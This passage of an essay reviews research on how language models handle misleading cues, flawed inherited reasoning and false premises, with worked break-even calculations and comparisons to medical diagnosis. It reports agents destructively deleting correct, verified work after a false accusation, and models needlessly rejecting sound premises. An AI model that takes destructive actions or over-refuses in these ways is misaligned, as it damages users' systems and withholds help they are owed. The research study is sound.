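Another approach is to train the model on questions where it gains nothing by following a hint. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, added statements such as "90% of people choose X" to exam questions and made them right half the time. The model received a small bonus for a readable format. For questions with two options, the rest of its reward was as follows.

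| The majority supposedly favours | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong option | 1 + γ₁ | −γ₁ |
| The right option | 1 | −γ₂ |

The positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of the bonus and penalties. There is no bonus for agreeing with a majority that is right, because that could teach the model to follow every majority. Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy is therefore to ignore the majority. This is true if the model can answer correctly on its own. If it is guessing, the average reward is (1 − γ₁)/2 for following the majority and (1 + γ₁ − γ₂)/2 for contradicting it. The second is higher unless γ₂ is at least twice γ₁, so the reward can favour contradicting the majority when the model is unsure.

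Accuracy rose whether the cue was right or wrong. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 246 validation questions. The authority and distraction cues did not appear in training.

| Cue | Correct when the cue is right | Correct when the cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed majority | 71.3% → 78.3% | 63.3% → 68.7% |
| Supposed authority | 69.5% → 89.4% | 60.5% → 74.0% |
| Distracting remark | 78.8% → 81.7% | 45.9% → 73.9% |

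Wang and colleagues present this as independence that transfers to new kinds of cue. But accuracy with no cue also rose, from 66.2% to 80.8%, so much of the gain came from answering these questions better in general. If a cue had lost its influence, the gap between accuracy with and without it should have shrunk. The gap shrank from 33 percentage points to 8 for distracting remarks, but it barely changed for the supposed majority and grew from 9 points to 15 for the supposed authority. In a smaller model, all three gaps shrank. On test questions from subjects outside the training data, the larger model's accuracy with misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%.

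The training suits settings where suggestions carry no information, since a cue that is right half of the time is no better than chance when there are two options. A colleague or another agent is usually right more often than that. The method again resembles wariness, although the model still did well when the cue was right.

### Recovering from someone else's reasoning

A receiver often inherits a line of reasoning, not just a verdict. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* by measuring how strongly such reasoning steers a model. They gave models harmful requests and made them continue from the first 200 words of reasoning by a less safe model. The largest model's share of safe replies fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. Good reasoning raised the share of safe replies from weaker models, and flawed openings also led to more mistakes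 in mathematics.

The RECAP training method gives a model the opening of a flawed line of reasoning and has it write the rest. The opening leads towards helping with a harmful request, or towards refusing a harmless one that sounds dangerous. The model earns a reward only for a good final reply, so it has to abandon the reasoning it was given. Training adjusts the model only for the words it wrote itself.

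The table compares RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings, for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies after a flawed opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe replies to disguised harmful requests, no opening | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful replies to harmless requests that sound dangerous | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
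| Correct answers in mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

The gain carried over to requests without an opening, to openings from a different model, and to several kinds of disguised request that were not in the training data. The model did not get worse at handling harmless requests or at mathematics.

Two variations help explain the result. When the openings contained good reasoning, training worked less well than it did without openings, probably because the model could earn the reward by continuing what it had been given. When every safety prompt had a flawed opening, the model learned less about how to start well on its own. The researchers got the best balance by adding openings to half of the prompts.

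RECAP combines the two medical treatments. The model practises telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the training includes errors in both directions, so the model can't succeed by always refusing. But every opening in training was wrong, so the model may have learned to distrust inherited reasoning in general. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the trained model still benefits from good reasoning when it is given some, and test it on false facts, since these openings concerned what the model should do and not what is true. Peng and colleagues leave recovery from flawed mathematics to future work, partly because it is harder to choose which wrong steps make good practice.

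### Practice in checking premises

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, trained models directly on questions about photographs, including some with false premises. One AI model picked out a fact from each image, such as an object's colour, and another wrote a question that assumed either that fact or a false substitute. For a photograph of a red bus, a false-premise question might be "Why has the blue bus stopped?" The dataset covers 13 kinds of premise, from the presence of an object to common-sense knowledge.

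The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on answers that examined the premise and pointed out any error. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards for the right format, the right answer and reasoning that supported the answer. A separate model judged the reasoning, because a model can give the right answer even when its reasoning contradicts that answer.

Overall, the model classified 79.5% of premises correctly after training, up from 75.9%. The published rates imply that it caught about 70% of false premises, compared with 64% before, and wrongly rejected about 11% of sound ones, compared with 12%. The improvement is modest, but it did not come from rejecting premises indiscriminately. Li and colleagues used the same automated process to produce the training and test questions, so the result does not show whether the skill extends to kinds of premise beyond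 the thirteen studied or to text without images.

Tong and colleagues trained models on problems that lacked a necessary fact, which is a related but different fault. An example would be a problem about how far a car travels in three hours that doesn't include its speed. The researchers created 120,000 incomplete problems by altering solvable ones, and rewarded five kinds of reply.

| Reply | Reward |
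|---|---|
| Asks for the speed | 1.0 |
| Answers "three times the speed" | 0.6 |
| States that the problem can't be solved | 0.3 |
| Assumes 60 km/h, says so and answers 180 km | −0.3 |
| Answers 180 km without comment | −1.0 |

About 30% of the training problems were incomplete. After this training, one model scored 51.7 on new incomplete problems, compared with 8.7 after training on solvable problems alone and 48.7 after training that rewarded only "I don't know". It also did well on two sets of unanswerable questions from other researchers. An AI judge scored the replies using the same categories that determined the training rewards, which favours this method over the others.

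Training on incomplete problems slightly lowered accuracy on solvable ones. Accuracy on school mathematics was 91.5%, compared with 93.9% after training on solvable problems alone, while accuracy on harder competition problems was almost unchanged. Raising the share of incomplete problems to 50% improved the handling of missing facts but lowered scores on ordinary reasoning. Early in training, the models learned to decline to answer, and only later did they learn to ask useful questions.

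Both methods resemble practice in telling similar diseases apart, because they present sound and faulty questions side by side and the model has to find the difference. But they teach a way of checking, while the Brazilian residents learned which findings separate particular diseases. A closer parallel to the residents' training would teach a model how hepatitis differs from diseases that resemble it, then suggest a wrong diagnosis in a case of jaundice and in a case of chronic diarrhoea. If the model resisted only the suggestion about jaundice, its specific knowledge would be protecting it. If it resisted both, the researchers would need to add correct suggestions to find out whether it was simply rejecting every suggestion.

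## When does questioning a premise cost more than accepting it?

Questioning premises does more harm than good when most of the doubts are mistaken, unless the few errors it catches are very serious. Most premises are true. Someone who asks how to store the insulin their doctor prescribed assumes they have a doctor, a prescription and some insulin, and a model that disputed each point would be useless. A ward doctor who diagnosed every patient again from scratch would repeat tests, delay treatment and sometimes replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

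In theory, a message can't hurt a receiver who is free to ignore it. Gong and colleagues started from this principle and found that their receiving agents could not reliably ignore wrong messages. A developer may therefore want to withhold some messages, but withholding a right one deprives the receiver of correct information.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a checker flags messages that look wrong and the system discards them. Discarding a wrong message gains g points of accuracy on average, and discarding a right one loses h. If a share p of the flagged messages are truly wrong, the average result per flagged message is

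p × g − (1 − p) × h

This is positive only when

p > h / (g + h)

If discarding a right message loses as much as discarding a wrong one gains, discarding flagged messages is worthwhile only when more than half of them are wrong. If the loss is four times the gain, at least 80% must be wrong.

Gong and colleagues measured g and h by hiding the sender's message from a receiver that had its own evidence. They put the break-even share at about 66% for the BIRD database queries and 94% for 2WikiMultihopQA. The MuSiQue threshold in the table is a rough calculation from their published averages. The last two columns show how their error detector performed.

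| Test set | Gain g | Loss h | Break-even share | Flagged messages that were wrong | Score before and after hiding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 10.9 | 20.7 | 66% | 92% | 40.0 → 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 6.7 | about 19 | about 74% | 81% | 53.9 → 55.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 1.7 | 25.4 | 94% | 35% | 74.2 → 73.0 |

The score rose on the two sets where the detector beat the threshold and fell on the third, as the rule predicts. The changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so they only weakly support the rule. The gain on BIRD was 6 points rather than the predicted 3 or so, probably because the flagged messages were not typical.

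The 94% threshold is high because hiding a wrong message on 2WikiMultihopQA gained so little. The estimate of that gain is imprecise because it rests on only 16 wrong messages. If the true gain were 10 points, the threshold would fall to 72%.

Hiding every message is the same as flagging all of them. On BIRD, where 61% of the messages were wrong, just below the threshold, hiding every message lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where 13% were wrong, it lowered the score by 21.8 points.

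The threshold also depends on what happens after the detector raises an alarm. When Gong and colleagues hid the message and passed the question to a different receiver, the gains were larger and the losses smaller. From the published averages, the thresholds work out to about 37% on BIRD and 33% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The same detector that had lowered the 2WikiMultihopQA score then raised it from 74.2 to 76.9. Some of that improvement came from using a stronger model, which a developer could do without a detector.

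### Why most alarms can be false

A checker that sounds accurate may still fall well short of these thresholds. Suppose 5% of premises are false, and a checker catches 80% of the false ones but also objects to 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 premises:

| | Checker objects | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True premise | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 40 of the 135 objections, or about 30%, are right. Catching every false premise would raise that share only to 34%, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of true premises. The checker would have to object to no more than about 2% of true premises to reach the 66% threshold, and to fewer than 0.3% to reach 94%.

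The same checker looks much better on a test where half the premises are false, because 89% of its objections are then right. Developers who choose a method based on such a test may make their system worse in ordinary use.

### Weak checks on ordinary questions

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found this problem in published methods for catching false presuppositions. They tested the methods on four sets of questions, including patients' questions about cancer and invented ones such as which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 meant correcting a false presupposition clearly and accurately, or answering a sound question without challenging it.

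The researchers labelled 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found that about 13% contained a false presupposition. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash answering the cancer questions without access to documents. The averages are calculated from the published distribution of scores.

| Method | False presupposition | Sound question | Average if 13% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
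| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Instructions tuned on false presuppositions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Instructions tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Decide first whether a presupposition is false | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

The methods best at catching false presuppositions did worst on questions without them. Instructions tuned only on questions with false presuppositions would beat answering directly only if at least 47% of questions contained one. Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is best overall, although in this case instructions tuned on both kinds of question did about as well.

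The main weakness was the fact-checking step. Given individual presuppositions from the cancer questions, Gemini rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. When it reasoned before answering, it accepted 25 of the true ones. Web search made little difference on the cancer questions, but Gemini accepted 76% of the true presuppositions in the invented questions when it could search. Models tended to reject presuppositions they could not prove, much as Wagner's small models challenged sound premises when told to check.

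The case for direct answers is weaker than it looks from the averages. A model that never objects gets a perfect score on questions with sound premises, even if its answers are wrong. Missed falsehoods and needless corrections also count equally in the average, but a false belief about cancer treatment can do far more harm than an unnecessary caveat. And with a sample of 100 questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in medicine and law, where the public knows less.

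### Correct work undone by a false accusation

An agent can also doubt the wrong thing. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an agent has finished a task correctly, or taken over finished work, when a message blames that work for a later problem. The files give good reasons to leave the work alone, but the facts that would settle the dispute are on systems the agent can't reach. The best response is to keep the work and ask for evidence.

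In one of the 365 tasks, a manager blamed an approved setting that links a website to its security certificate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol noted that no replacement certificate existed and that the site needed the setting for secure connections, but it deleted the setting anyway, which cut off those connections. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

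The researchers tested 14 recent models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and measured damage by replaying later events, such as visits to the website. False accusations led agents to damage correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and 60.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the change. Stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had often already cited evidence against the accusation, as in about 59% of the damaging runs by Claude Opus 5. Gong and colleagues' receivers made the same mistake.

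Across all the models, agents that had built and verified the work themselves in the same session were 7 percentage points less likely to resist with evidence than agents that had inherited it with saved evidence.

These agents doubted that the work was correct because they accepted the premise that it had caused the problem. General advice to be more sceptical would not help them decide which premise to doubt. Mao and colleagues instead tried a rule that required new, independently checkable evidence before an agent reversed verified work. In tests with two models and four agent tools, the rule cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. The share fell to 11.9% with a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the request again.

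Every accusation in these tests was false, so an agent that refused all changes would have scored perfectly. The rule nearly required such refusal, because the agent was deliberately denied the facts needed to judge an accusation. It is unknown how often the rule would stop a necessary repair. The researchers suggest adding justified accusations to find out.

### Second thoughts in medicine

Reconsidering a diagnosis can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four written cases. Some gave their first impression, while others used guided reflection to consider two or six alternative diagnoses. Students who reflected changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right ones to wrong ones. Their final accuracy was 42% with two alternatives and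 41% with six, compared with 47% for first impressions. Chance could explain these differences, but there was no sign of a benefit. The right diagnosis appeared somewhere in the students' answers about 70% of the time, so they often thought of it without choosing it.

Doctors who choose what to reconsider seem to do less damage. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015), 47 residents diagnosed 16 cases quickly and were then invited to revise any answer. They revised only 60 of 745 diagnoses. Sixteen became fully correct, and three that had been fully correct no longer were. If gaining a correct diagnosis matters as much as losing one, revision helps overall when more than half of such changes are gains. Gains made up 16 of the residents' 19 changes, but only 30 of the students' 70. However, the residents left 420 of their 436 incorrect or partly correct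 answers without a fully correct diagnosis, so their selective checking also did little good.

A checklist can slow diagnosis and create false confidence. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 90 medical students diagnosed simulated patients who were short of breath, some with a list of 17 possible diagnoses. When the list included the right one, accuracy was 75%, compared with 49% for students without a list. When it didn't, accuracy was 43%, and chance could explain the difference from 49%. Yet those students took 4 minutes 20 seconds per case, compared with 2 minutes 59 seconds for students without a list, and their confidence was about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. They did not order more tests, but students without a list already ordered 24 of the 30 available, so there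 was little room for an increase.

A checklist may also make clinicians too reluctant to diagnose. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* reports that checklists for mental disorders helped therapists avoid diagnosing disorders in healthy people, but could lead them to miss more real disorders.

There is little evidence on testing from real wards, and the Michigan pilot could not establish whether its extra laboratory tests were useful. A trial of routine blood tests before every first outpatient visit gives a better idea of the burden of indiscriminate checking. According to *The Impact of a Standardized Pre-visit Laboratory Testing Panel*, patients had an average of seven more tests each, and the overall time to diagnosis was no shorter. One extra patient in 15 got a final diagnosis at the first visit, and most patients said they preferred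 that. The trial found no increase in other care, but *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the pediatric intensive care unit* warns that needless tests can lead to false positives, unnecessary treatment and anxiety.

### When a check is worth making

The break-even rule applies after an alarm. To decide whether to check at all, we also need the chance b that the premise is false, the share s of false premises that the check catches, the share f of true ones it wrongly rejects, and the cost c of the check itself:

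value of checking = b × s × g − (1 − b) × f × h − c

With the numbers from the earlier example, this is 0.04g − 0.095h − c. Even if c were zero, checking would be worthwhile only if g, the gain from rejecting a false premise, were more than about 2.4 times h, the loss from rejecting a true one.

High stakes can justify such a check. An emergency doctor may reasonably test for a heart attack that probably isn't there, because missing one could be fatal while a negative test does little harm. But high stakes justify checking only when accepting the premise is the greater danger. For the agent with the website, the dangerous step was acting on its doubt by deleting a working setting. It could have kept h small by investigating or asking a question without changing anything.

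Easy, reliable verification lowers both c and f. A program that compares a figure with the original company filing takes almost no effort to run and seldom rejects a correct number. But a model asked whether claims about cancer sound true may reject most of the true ones.

Evidence that conflicts with the premise raises b. If the chance of a false premise rises from 5% to 50%, the same free check is worthwhile whenever g is more than an eighth of h. The headache patient's continuing drowsiness and her sixth visit were both evidence of this kind. Diagnostic pauses after a repeat visit to urgent care are based on the same idea.

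Checking in two steps can also reduce false alarms. If a second, independent check with the same error rates examined only the 135 premises flagged in the example, it would confirm 32 of the 40 false premises and about 10 of the 95 false alarms. About 77% of the remaining objections would then be right, instead of 30%. That would pass the BIRD threshold but not the 2WikiMultihopQA one, and the system would miss eight more false premises. The gain would be smaller if both checks used the same model, because it would probably make some of the same mistakes twice.
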